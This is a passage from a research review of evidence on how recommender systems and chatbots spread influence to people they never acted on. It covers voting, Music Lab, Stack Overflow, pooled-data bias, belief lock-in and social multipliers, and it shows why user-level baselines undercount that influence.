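Bond and colleagues studied a message encouraging people to vote. Sending it to one of a user's close friends raised the user's own chance of voting by more than half as much as sending it to the user directly, and users had about ten close friends on average. The researchers estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends. They think some of this influence probably passed face to face.

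The estimate for close friends is not very precise. When the researchers reassigned the messages at random in simulations, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 percentage points. The actual estimate, 0.224, is only a little outside that range.

It is also unclear whether the result shows a changed baseline. The friends were Facebook users too, and 98% of the whole sample got the message with faces, so nearly all of the friends had seen it themselves. The experiment therefore mostly measured the added effect of a friend's message on people who had received one themselves. In the notation above, it mostly compared two values of $Y_i(1;\mathbf{z}_{-i})$, whereas a changed baseline would be a difference between two values of $Y_i(0;\mathbf{z}_{-i})$.

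If showing the message to a close friend has the same effect on people who got no message themselves, and that effect adds up across ten close friends, turnout in the control group would have been about 2 percentage points higher than if Facebook had shown the message to nobody. That increase is around five times the direct effect of 0.39 points, and a designer who used the control group as the no-agent baseline would miss all of it.

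Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the 2010 experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with about 120 million users (according to the 2015 conference abstract *A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment*). Voting again rose among the close friends of people who got the message, and they report that the total effect on friends was likely larger than the direct effect. This makes it harder to dismiss the 2010 result as chance, but the friends were again Facebook users.

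### Visible popularity

Ana can be influenced by people she doesn't know through view counts, charts and trending lists, which show her what others chose. She may take popularity as a sign of quality, or start with whatever is at the top. Her choice then adds to the count the next person sees, so a small early lead can grow even if it was due to luck.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they were very unlikely to know. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free.

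The researchers assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight worlds were separate histories of the same market.

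The experiment had two versions. In the first, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the second, with 7,192 people, the influence groups saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share, meaning its fraction of all downloads in a world. They then measured how unpredictable that success was by comparing the song's share in every pair of worlds:

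$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{W}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left|m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\right|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, and $W$ is the number of worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song took 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, that pair would add a gap of 4 percentage points. Some gap would appear by chance even if nobody influenced anyone, so the researchers split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves for comparison.

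In both versions, the influence worlds differed from one another more than the two halves of the independent group did. All eight worlds were also more unequal than the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects were stronger in the second version. Songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

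The counts had little effect on how many songs people downloaded. In the first version, people downloaded an average of 1.2 songs in the influence worlds and 1.1 in the independent group. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. A platform that tracked only average downloads would have found almost no effect, even though visitors in different worlds were choosing different songs.

The second version of the original experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the counts from the effect of a song's position on the page. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports that Hogg and Lerman later found position had twice the impact of social influence, and that Abeliuk and colleagues found ranking added more to unpredictability than social influence did. It also describes another music experiment, run in a supervised computer lab, that found no evidence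 of social influence. But the first version of the original experiment listed songs in random order, and the effects still appeared, though they were weaker.

The original experiment also doesn't show that the counts changed anyone's taste. Someone who downloads a song because it is near the top of a list may like it no more than she would have otherwise. To use the result in a baseline for preferences, a designer would have to assume that people come to like what they choose.

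In the Music Lab, the counts influenced only the people who could see them, so what happened in the eight worlds did not affect visitors in the independent group. Most platforms have no such separation, because a user who turns off personalised recommendations still sees the view counts. If the system has steered other people towards political videos, those videos look popular to Ana even if the system has never recommended one to her, and this changes her user-level baseline. The baseline could also differ between runs of history with the same system and users, as the songs' success differed between the eight worlds.

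A platform can also display false popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity displayed for songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. These participants, too, had all used the site.

### Beliefs about what others think normal

People also act on what they believe others do or approve of, whatever their own opinion. If Ana thinks most people ask a chatbot about their relationships, she may feel less awkward about doing it herself, even if she is wrong. A personalised feed can easily mislead her about what is common, because it shows her only a selection. She can also form the belief by watching the people around her, so this influence could reach someone who has never used the system.

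In the Facebook experiment, users who saw how many people had clicked "I Voted", but not their friends' faces, voted no more than the control group. The count showed that voting was common, so this suggests that a large number of strangers matters less than a few people one knows. The standard error on the comparison with the control group was 0.28 percentage points, though, so the experiment could have missed an effect of 0.39 points.

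Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied norms about chatbots more directly. They asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a summary of a survey the person had filled in for another, and had no information about the rest. Before the first session and after the last, participants answered questions about their attitudes towards advice from AI and from people, and towards norms for dealing with both.

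One study's main finding was that repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. The study also reports that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. If a user stops asking her friends for advice, her friends are likely to notice and may start to see this as normal.

Akbulut and colleagues measured only users, not their friends, so the study can't show that a norm spread. Every group also used a chatbot, so random assignment supports comparisons between kinds of chatbot, but changes over the five days could partly come from answering the same questions again or from thinking about relationships every day. To measure the baseline, a study would have to survey users' friends who never used the chatbot, as well as friends of people who weren't offered one.

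### What chatbot users take into other conversations

For a chatbot's influence to reach other people through conversation, its users have to behave differently with them after talking to it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this first step in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 people whether economic growth helps protect the environment, and had each of them discuss it with a chatbot for about five minutes. One version always agreed with the participant, another always disagreed, and a third gave an argument on each side. All three used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model more than three years old when the study appeared.

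59% of participants changed their stance after using the chatbot that disagreed, compared with 31% after the balanced one and 33% after the one that agreed. Only the difference between 59% and 31% was statistically significant.

Each participant then spent about ten minutes discussing the same question by text with a person who disagreed with them. Song and colleagues counted how often participants expressed agreement with that person:

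| Earlier chatbot | Turns expressing agreement | Turns expressing disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 49% | 12% |
| Balanced | 39% | 11% |
| Always disagreed | 31% | 14% |

People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot were more agreeable afterwards. After correction for multiple comparisons, the chatbot that always agreed and the one that always disagreed led to significantly different conversations, but neither had a significantly different effect from the balanced chatbot. The difference between the two extremes is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treats 502 turns as independent, though each participant contributed about six. Song and colleagues had no group that skipped the chatbot, and they caution that people may react differently on topics closer to their identity.

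The researchers measured only the behaviour of people who had used a chatbot. Each participant's conversation partner was a research assistant who followed a script, disagreeing at first and then gradually moving towards a consensus. The script kept the conversations comparable, but it also prevented the researchers from learning whether participants influenced their partner. The experiment supports the first half of contagion, from the system to the user, but leaves open whether an ordinary partner would come away with a different opinion.

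Users could also pass on language. If words that chatbots favour became more common in unscripted speech, this alone would not show that chatbots influence people who never use them. A speaker could have learned such a word from a chatbot, from a text that somebody wrote with one, or from a colleague, and only the last is a person-to-person route. To infer much about anyone's baseline from the word's rise in frequency, a researcher would need to know whether the speaker used chatbots and whether the word was already spreading before chatbots became common.

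### People who had not used the system

Two experiments from 2026 did measure people whom the system had not acted on, and neither found reliable evidence of spillover.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on one another's posts. The researchers gave fairly inexperienced users small symbolic awards worth about a dollar. Each award came from an account that either looked human or called itself a bot, and carried a short message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that got no award, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

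The researchers compared each recipient's activity in the 12 hours after the award with their activity beforehand. No kind of award made people post more, and those who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group. To look for spillover, the researchers counted the votes and replies that recipients' later posts got from users who had received no award in the experiment. Bot awards did not detectably increase these votes and replies. When an account that looked human praised someone's moral integrity, that person's later posts got more votes than the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

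Since the awards did not make recipients more active, the recipients had little influence to pass on. The bots also didn't converse or argue for an opinion. Oda and colleagues say that the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects across nine conditions, and an earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups found that awards increased effort. Their result is some evidence that influence from simple bots doesn't spread easily, but it is little evidence about chatbots that persuade.

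The healthcare experiment is more informative because its chatbot clearly changed what happened to its users. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, for a month in 2025. They first randomly divided 179 physicians into two groups. In one group, of 117 physicians, a random half of the patients who booked online got access to a medical chatbot before their visit. Patients of the other 62 physicians got no access. The researchers analysed 17,676 completed visits.

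The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Access to it made a prescription 4.6 percentage points less likely, against an average of 87%, and a diagnostic test 2.7 points more likely, against an average of 23%. People used the chatbot in only 17.1% of the visits for which they were offered access, so the estimated effects on those who used it were much larger: a prescription was 27 points less likely and a test 16 points more likely. The changes were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere.

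The chatbot therefore influenced the decisions of physicians who had not been given it, through what their patients brought to the consultation. This effect passed from one person to another, but it was on the care of the patient who had been offered the chatbot. Chen and colleagues then asked whether the chatbot also changed how those physicians treated their other patients.

Chen and colleagues' design separates the two baselines unusually well. When patients without access to the chatbot had a physician who also saw patients with access, their care shows $Y_i(0;\mathbf{z}_{-i})$, the user-level baseline. When their physician saw no patients with access, it shows something close to $Y_i(0;\mathbf{0})$, the population baseline. The study found no statistically significant difference between these groups in prescriptions, tests or return visits. Physicians ordered tests in 21% to 22% of visits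 in both groups, compared with 24.7% when the patient had been offered the chatbot. The overall difference between the two sets of physicians disappeared once the experiment ended.

The physicians seem to have noticed a difference. Chen and colleagues had not told them about the experiment, but afterwards asked them what share of their patients had used AI before a visit. Physicians who had seen chatbot users guessed 25.2% on average, and the others guessed 16.2%. In a survey, about 81% of the chatbot users who replied said they had told their physician about the chatbot.

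This is good evidence that physicians carried over little of what they did for chatbot users to their other patients, at least within a month and at this level of use. But the chatbot played a part in only 8.6% of these physicians' completed online bookings, and perhaps 6% of all their visits including walk-ins. Physicians who hear the same advice from half of their patients might change their habits, even if hearing it from a few has no effect. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the level of exposure in their experiment.

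Physicians could also have learned from one another, which would make the two groups of patients look more alike than they should. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because physicians saw patients in separate rooms and prescribing stayed stable among physicians who met no chatbot users.

Three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a visit, though the result was only marginally significant and the fall in prescriptions had faded. The study did not follow the patients' families and friends. If patients repeated the chatbot's advice at home, the hospital's comparison of physicians would not have detected it.

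## How do a shared model and a shared stock of content link users?

Users can affect one another without talking or seeing what the others do. A system that learns from everyone's behaviour may change Ana's recommendations because strangers clicked on something. Strangers can also change the public writing Ana finds when she looks something up, by asking a chatbot instead of posting their questions or by writing with its help.

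### Learning from everyone's clicks

Most platforms keep one record of who watched what and train every version of their recommender on it. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, argues that this breaks the no-interference assumption even if users have no contact. What one version shows today depends on what another version showed yesterday. Companies still pool data across versions because a single database is simple to run and splitting it would leave each model with less training data.

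Suppose Ana's platform tests a new recommender that promotes fresh political videos, while Ana keeps the old one. The old recommender is unlikely to show her a video that hardly anyone has watched. But once the new recommender has shown that video to thousands of other people and many have clicked, the old recommender, which uses the same click data, ranks it highly for people like Ana and shows it to her too. Visitors to the Music Lab followed other people's choices because they could see the download counts. Ana may see no count, but other people's clicks still affect what she is shown because the recommender uses them to rank videos.

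Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*, because the two algorithms live partly off each other's data. In their simplified model, the outcome of a user $i$ who has the old algorithm is

$$Y_i(0;\mathbf{z}_{-i}) = c_0 + \sum_{j\neq i} \gamma_{0z_j}\,w_{ij}$$

Here $c_0$ is the part that does not depend on other users, such as the effect of the old algorithm itself. The weight $w_{ij}$ says how much user $j$'s behaviour informs user $i$'s recommendations. The factor $\gamma_{0z_j}$ depends on which algorithm user $j$ has: $\gamma_{01}$ is what the old algorithm gains from data produced by a user of the new one, and $\gamma_{00}$ is what it gains from a user of the old one. If everyone except Ana moves to the new algorithm, her outcome changes by

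$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,(\gamma_{01}-\gamma_{00})$$

This is the gap between her user-level and population baselines, when the baseline means being served by the old algorithm. It is largest for people whose tastes resemble those of many other users.

Brennan and colleagues looked for such a gap in an experiment on a large commercial recommender with millions of users. They tested a new algorithm that boosted recently published content, and assigned whole countries to either the new algorithm or the existing one. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) explain this assignment in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* as a way to keep friends in the same group. Users in the control countries also began to consume more of the recently published content, although their algorithm had not changed. The increase was larger in control countries whose users had watched much the same content as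 users in treated countries before the experiment. Among treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference.

The interference therefore seems to have mainly affected the baseline. How much recent content an untreated user watched depended on how the platform treated others, but this mattered little for treated users. However, the evidence is a correlation between countries in a before-and-after comparison, and Brennan and colleagues say it is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar viewing habits may also share a language, news events and some cross-border friendships, any of which could have raised interest in the same new videos.

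Pooled data can also make the old algorithm perform better in a test than it would alone. Li and colleagues analyse a "greedy" algorithm that always recommends the item with the best record so far. Alone, it can settle on a mediocre item and never discover a better one, so its losses relative to always showing the best item grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that experiments, its losses stay below a fixed limit because it learns from the other algorithm's experiments. A test that pools data can therefore rank the greedy algorithm first even though it would do worse if the platform used it for everyone. This reversal happens only when the worse algorithm experiments too little, not when it experiments too much.

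Jeunen produced a similar reversal in a simulation of 11 items with click probabilities from 5% to 15%. With pooled data, the greedy methods beat two methods that deliberately try uncertain items. With separate data, Thompson sampling, one of those two, did best. Jeunen says the simulation is far simpler than a real platform, but it shows how pooling data can make a control group misleading. The old algorithm benefits from the new one's discoveries, so control users do not show what users would be like if everyone had the old algorithm.

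### A campaign that may have reached its control group

For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The platform stopped the boost for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The boost altered about 0.25% of the content recommended to treated users each day.

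Treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than control users did, and 2.18% more time overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest in celebrity content that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then changed what it showed. Consistent with this, treated users' feeds shifted towards categories that often appear alongside celebrity videos, while their viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change detectably. The researchers cannot fully rule out the simpler explanation that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform.

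The same recommender also served the control group. If it learned from treated users that certain videos were worth showing, it probably showed them to some control users as well, which would make the difference between the groups smaller than the campaign's full effect. Luo and colleagues therefore call their estimates "conservative lower bounds". They did not measure this spillover, but they expect it to have been limited because the platform treated few users, changed little of what they saw, updated its models in batches and based each feed mainly on that user's own history. The estimates are lower bounds only if control users moved in the same direction as treated users.

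Whether pooled learning shifts a no-agent baseline depends on the default policy. The 2022 recommender simulations used random recommendations, which don't depend on anyone's clicks, so pooled learning could not have shifted the baseline even if the simulated users had shared a platform. A real platform is more likely to give an untreated user its previous recommender, which usually keeps learning from other users, or an unpersonalised list of popular videos, which depends entirely on other users' choices.

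### When a chatbot learns beliefs from the people it advises

Developers mostly train a language model to suit its users as a group, whereas a personalised recommender can learn something different about each user. The language model is trained on what people write and on which answers they prefer. It then influences what people think, and some of that thinking goes into later training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief and become too confident to correct it.

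Their model has $N-1$ people and one language model, all estimating an unknown number $\mu$. At each step, a person takes a new noisy measurement of $\mu$ and combines the average of her own measurements with the language model's current estimate. The language model combines the estimates of all the people. Each estimate has a *precision*, the inverse of its variance, which measures how confident its holder is, and more precise estimates count for more.

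Two numbers describe trust. The model multiplies each person's precision by $\lambda_1$ before using her estimate, and each person multiplies the model's precision by $\lambda_2$. A value of 1 means using the other's precision unchanged, and 0 means ignoring the other's estimate. The people do not communicate with one another, so trust between any two of them is zero.

The trouble comes from double counting. A person treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, although her own earlier estimate helped to produce it. Let $q_t$ be the precision of a typical person's combined estimate at step $t$. Her confidence goes to the model with weight $\lambda_1$, along with that of the other $N-2$ people, and comes back one step later with weight $\lambda_2$. After the round trip,

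$$q_{t+2} = (\text{precision from actual measurements}) + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q_t$$

If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below 1, each round trip returns less confidence than went in, so new measurements keep their influence and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to time, so later measurements soon count for almost nothing and early errors persist. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the true value is then zero. They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9 the estimates approached the truth, at 1.0 they did so with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

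The number of users therefore matters even though they never meet. If both kinds of trust are 0.1, multiplying them by the number of users gives 0.5 for 50 users, and all of them eventually learn the truth. For 200 users the product is 2, and all of them become certain of something false.

A person who ignores the model has $\lambda_2 = 0$, so she relies on her own measurements and reaches the truth however many other people use the model. Her user-level baseline therefore equals her population baseline, and only users' outcomes depend on how many others use the model. In the recent-content experiment, by contrast, the untreated users' outcomes depended on others and the treated users' outcomes hardly did. The lock-in model resembles the discussion group that Ana could join only through the system.

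That protection disappears once people talk to each other. Suppose Ana ignores the model but gives some weight to Ben, who uses it. Above the threshold, Ben's confidence grows exponentially while Ana's own evidence does not, so under the same updating rule her estimate ends up at Ben's false value, however little she trusts him. Qiu and colleagues' general theorem allows trust between people, but their main example leaves it out.

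Two features of the theoretical model may make lock-in look more likely or worse than it is. First, it assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows. If the shared model gave each person a weight of $1/(N-1)$, averaging its users instead of adding up their confidence, the product would be $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger. Second, the theorem does not give the size of the error in the final value. That value is built from everyone's early measurements, so a large group would usually settle close to the truth if errors were independent, because they would partly cancel, but not if users shared the same errors from the start.

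### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that the simulated people believed to be an expert. In each round, the authority read all 100 opinions and issued a summary, and then each simulated person revised their opinion. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations.

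On every topic, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, opinions started out split between two camps and after 200 rounds had gathered at about 0.9. Qiu and colleagues got the same kind of result in eight runs. But the believers and the authority were copies of one model, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's own leanings or its readiness to accept what an expert tells it. Real people also have friends, news and experience to weigh against what a chatbot says.

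For evidence from real use, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is based on how large a branch of the tree is needed to contain two concepts chosen at random. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

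| What they tested | What they found |
|---|---|
| Diversity over time, GPT-4 users | It fell |
| Diversity over time, GPT-3.5 Turbo users | It rose for moral, political and religious concepts, and fell for all concepts together |
| A sudden change in the trend when a new model version arrived | The trend turned downward at all three dates with enough data |
| Diversity in the same heavy users' messages after updates | It was lower on all six measures, but significantly lower on only two |

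The third result supports the hypothesis best, because most other influences on what people talk about change gradually. It was less consistent under the alternative measures of diversity, especially for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. Besides having learned from more recent human data, a new version can differ from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks.

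The data also record what people typed to a chatbot, which is not a direct record of what they believe. A narrower range of topics could mean that users had learned what the chatbot was good for. Since WildChat includes only chatbot users, it cannot show whether anyone's baseline changed.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

On Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, the answer to a question about why some code fails stays online for anyone with the same problem. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can read the answer. A shift from Stack Overflow to chatbots can therefore affect people who have never used a chatbot.

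del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured this shift after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Posting on Stack Overflow had been falling for years, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022. It then fell to about 40,000 within six months. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the earlier decline, they compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered university and research mathematics, at which the free version was then poor.

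Six months after the release, posting on Stack Overflow was down by about 25% relative to these sites. Much like Luo and colleagues, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this a lower bound because ChatGPT probably affected the comparison sites too. They found that posting fell similarly among beginners and experts and that the votes posts received changed little, so the lost posts were not only poor or elementary ones. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages.

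Researchers disagree about which contributions disappeared. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites one study that found the decline concentrated among newer users with few ties to the site, and another that found the remaining questions more complex and better documented. Researchers may disagree largely because they study different periods and measure quality differently.

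Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the site for longer in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysing more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. They used an AI model to grade a sample of the questions about Python, a popular programming language, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from an average of about a third before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Topics with many earlier questions, which gave language models the most to learn from, lost share to rarer topics. Han and colleagues found no similar shift between topics in an earlier period, before ChatGPT.

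These are shares of a shrinking total, so the site may be getting fewer advanced questions as well. The study also has no comparison site. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT appeared, but Han and colleagues note that enforcement was imperfect, so AI may have written some of the remaining posts.

People who don't use chatbots would lose the most when looking for help with new versions of common tools, because old answers stay online but fewer people are adding simple ones. This changes what untreated people can find, and a researcher who compared them with chatbot users would treat the change as part of the baseline. None of these studies followed such readers to see whether they learned less, switched to a chatbot or came to like different things.

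### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence for Wikipedia is less clear. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write encyclopedia articles with the same titles as 2,206 recent, popular Wikipedia pages, then compared the pages it could imitate well with those it could not. After ChatGPT's release, among articles up to six months old, the pages GPT-3.5 could imitate well had about 29,000 fewer monthly views per article than the trend in the other group would suggest. Edits also fell relative to the other group, by about seven a month per article, but this was significant only at the 10% level.

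Lyu and colleagues state that their method assumes ChatGPT did not affect the articles it imitates badly. If it did, perhaps by making editors more productive, the comparison would give only the additional effect on the articles it imitates well. Their graphs make this a practical concern, because views and edits of the easily imitated articles changed little after ChatGPT's release, while both rose for the comparison articles. The gap could mean that ChatGPT took readers away from articles that would otherwise have grown, or that something raised interest in the comparison articles. An earlier study of Wikipedia's total activity found no significant drop.

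More recently, in October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation found the decline after it changed how it tells human visitors from bots. Marshall Miller, a senior director at the foundation, attributed the decline to social media as well as generative AI, according to Gizmodo. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers to write the encyclopedia.

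Fewer readers would change what a non-user finds on Wikipedia only if editors also stopped writing, and the evidence on editors is mixed. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites interviews in which editors and other specialists expected AI tools to raise productivity but spread misinformation. It also cites work suggesting that language models make it easier for new editors to start but raise the standard expected of them.

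### Better stories that resemble one another

Chatbots also affect what people publish. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. A third worked alone. Some of the others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

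Ratings of novelty were 5.4% higher for writers who could ask for one idea and 8.1% higher for those who could ask for five. Ratings of usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, were 3.7% higher with one idea and 9.0% higher with five. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

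Doshi and Hauser also used a language model to measure how similar each story was to the others written under the same conditions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for stories by people working alone spanned about 8 points. Access to one AI idea raised a story's score by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, each roughly a tenth of that range. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but the stories as a whole become less varied.

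Each writer in this experiment would have written the same story whatever help the others had. But a story's similarity to the rest depends on the help every writer had, and the higher novelty ratings may too. Each rater read six stories drawn at random from a mixture of assisted and unassisted ones. Someone who read only assisted stories might notice the resemblance and find each one less original, so the benefit to a writer could shrink as more writers use the same model. Doshi and Hauser did not test this. They also used one model and one kind of help, and *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* stresses that the effects of such tools vary with users' skill, the task and how much people rely on the output.

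One of their results concerns people who had received no help from the AI. Raters scored each story on whether it had changed what they expected from future stories, and they gave higher scores to stories whose writers could ask for five AI ideas. A system that only the writer had used might therefore shift a reader's expectations. But the raters judged this change themselves, straight after reading a few very short stories, and the experiment did not check whether it lasted or affected what they chose to read next.

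## Does a penalty computed user by user miss collective influence?

A penalty computed user by user misses collective influence whenever the system changes people it has not acted on. If a platform's system serves everyone, a penalty based on Ana's user-level baseline counts only the direct effect on her. It misses the spillover effect, $Y(0;\mathbf{1})-Y(0;\mathbf{0})$, which is the difference between her baseline if the system served everyone else and her baseline if it served no one. The spillover can be zero or nearly all of the total change in Ana. It can also be negative, in which case the penalty counts more influence than the system had.

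Four simple models give an idea of the sizes. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Situation | Change according to the user-level baseline | Change according to the population baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Friends amplify one another's interest | 1 | 5 |
| A group talks its way to one opinion | 0.014 | 0.878 |
| A norm changes once a majority accepts it | None in the norm | The norm changes |
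| Pupils judge themselves against classmates | 1 | 0 |

These are plain differences in preferences. Carroll and colleagues multiply such differences by the content a user chose, but they subtract the same kind of baseline, so an error in the baseline carries over into their penalty.

### Friends who amplify one another's interest

Suppose Ana's interest in politics is the sum of a push from the system and a fraction $\beta$ of her friends' average interest:

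$$y_i = a z_i + \beta\,\bar{y}_{-i}$$

Here $z_i$ is her treatment, as before, $a$ is the size of the push, and $\bar{y}_{-i}$ is the average interest of the others. Suppose $a = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$ in a large group where everyone influences everyone equally. When the system starts serving the whole group, the push raises each person's interest by 1. Because everyone else's interest has also risen by 1, each person gains another 0.8, then another 0.64, and so on, for a total rise of $1/(1-0.8)=5$.

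If the system leaves out only Ana, her friends still reach 5, and she reaches 0.8 × 5 = 4. The user-level comparison therefore shows a change of 1 and misses the other 4. In a large group, the fraction it misses equals $\beta$, because the total change is $a/(1-\beta)$ and the user-level change is $a$.

The ratio of the two is the *social multiplier*. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, used this model to explain why a cause can seem to matter more in group data than in individual data. They estimated the multiplier among students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. For joining social groups, it was 1.4 on dormitory floors of 8 people and 2.2 in dormitories of 28. Academic achievement spread only weakly. If preferences on a platform spread as joining social groups did, a user-level penalty would miss 29% of the change in the smaller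 groups and 55% in the larger ones.

Glaeser and colleagues estimated multipliers for crime of 1.7 for American counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. They call these estimates extremely high and say they don't necessarily believe them. A multiplier can look larger than it is when people in one place share unmeasured causes of crime. They also point out that multipliers are rarely large unless $\beta$ is at least about a third.

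Other evidence suggests that $\beta$ is often small. According to Joshua Angrist, studies that vary people's peers at random, or nearly so, have found few effects large enough to matter socially. He was writing mainly about whether pupils do better among able schoolmates, and the effect of friends on one another's political interests may differ. Still, 0.8 is high, and a designer should not assume it without evidence.

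The user-level comparison also misses more when people have many weak influences than when they have one strong one. If Ana's only friend is Ben, her own push raises Ben's interest, which in turn raises hers further. The comparison includes this feedback, so it captures 2.8 of the 5 points. In a group of ten, it captures 1.3.

The share of influence that the penalty misses also depends on whether people respond to how their friends have changed or only to what the system showed those friends. In the second case, which corresponds to direct interference, a change in one person doesn't cause further changes in others. Everyone gains 1 from the system and 0.8 from what their friends saw, and the penalty misses 44% of the total of 1.8.

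If $\beta$ were 0.8 for every topic, the designer could correct the error by multiplying the penalty by five. But people influence each other more on some topics than on others. Suppose the system's push towards politics is 1 and its push towards cooking is 2, and that people talk to their friends about politics ($\beta=0.8$) but not about cooking ($\beta=0$). The push towards politics then changes the population by 5 and the push towards cooking changes it by 2. A user-level penalty would be twice as large for cooking, so the system would choose politics if the two earned the same engagement.

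The user-level comparison can't detect a change in $\beta$ either. If people relied more on their friends, so that $\beta$ rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the total change would double from 5 to 10 while the user-level comparison still showed 1. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a similar risk for large numbers of AI agents that respond to one another. Its social multiplier grows as agents defer more to their peers, and it considers the case where deference rises under stress. The harm is then a *fixed point*, the level at which every agent's behaviour already fits everyone else's, rather than the sum of what each agent would do alone. The paper's numbers, like the ones here, are illustrative.

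In this example, treating Ana in a group of 100 friends raises her own interest by 1.03 and each of the other 99 people's by 0.04, for a total of 5. A penalty that counted each action's effect on everybody would therefore add up to the right amount for these friends, but the designer would need to know who influences whom, and how strongly.

### A group that talks its way to one opinion

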